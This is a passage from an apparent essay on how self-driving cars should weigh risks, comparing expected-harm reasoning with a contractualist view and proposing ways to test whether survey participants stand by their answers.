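The hardest cases arise when people's answers conflict with minimising expected harm. A machine that shared the participants' indifference between Harry's two plans could choose either one. Over 1,000 independent choices, always raising the risk from 0% to 95% would kill about 3,800 bystanders, while always raising it from 95% to 100% would add only about 200 deaths. Someone who minimises expected harm will call the indifference a mistake. A contractualist could reply that people who already face a 95% risk have a strong claim not to lose their last chance of survival, but it is hard to see how that claim could justify 3,600 more deaths.

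Researchers could test whether people stand by such answers by showing them the totals for a whole fleet. They could also ask about p directly, such as whether a car should risk injuring its passenger to avoid a shape that has a 5% chance of being a child. Answers that people stood by after these questions would be much better evidence of what the public wants than choices between two groups of clearly labelled victims. They still could not settle how the car should treat the people its detector most often misses, because those people object to bearing a risk that others accepted for them.
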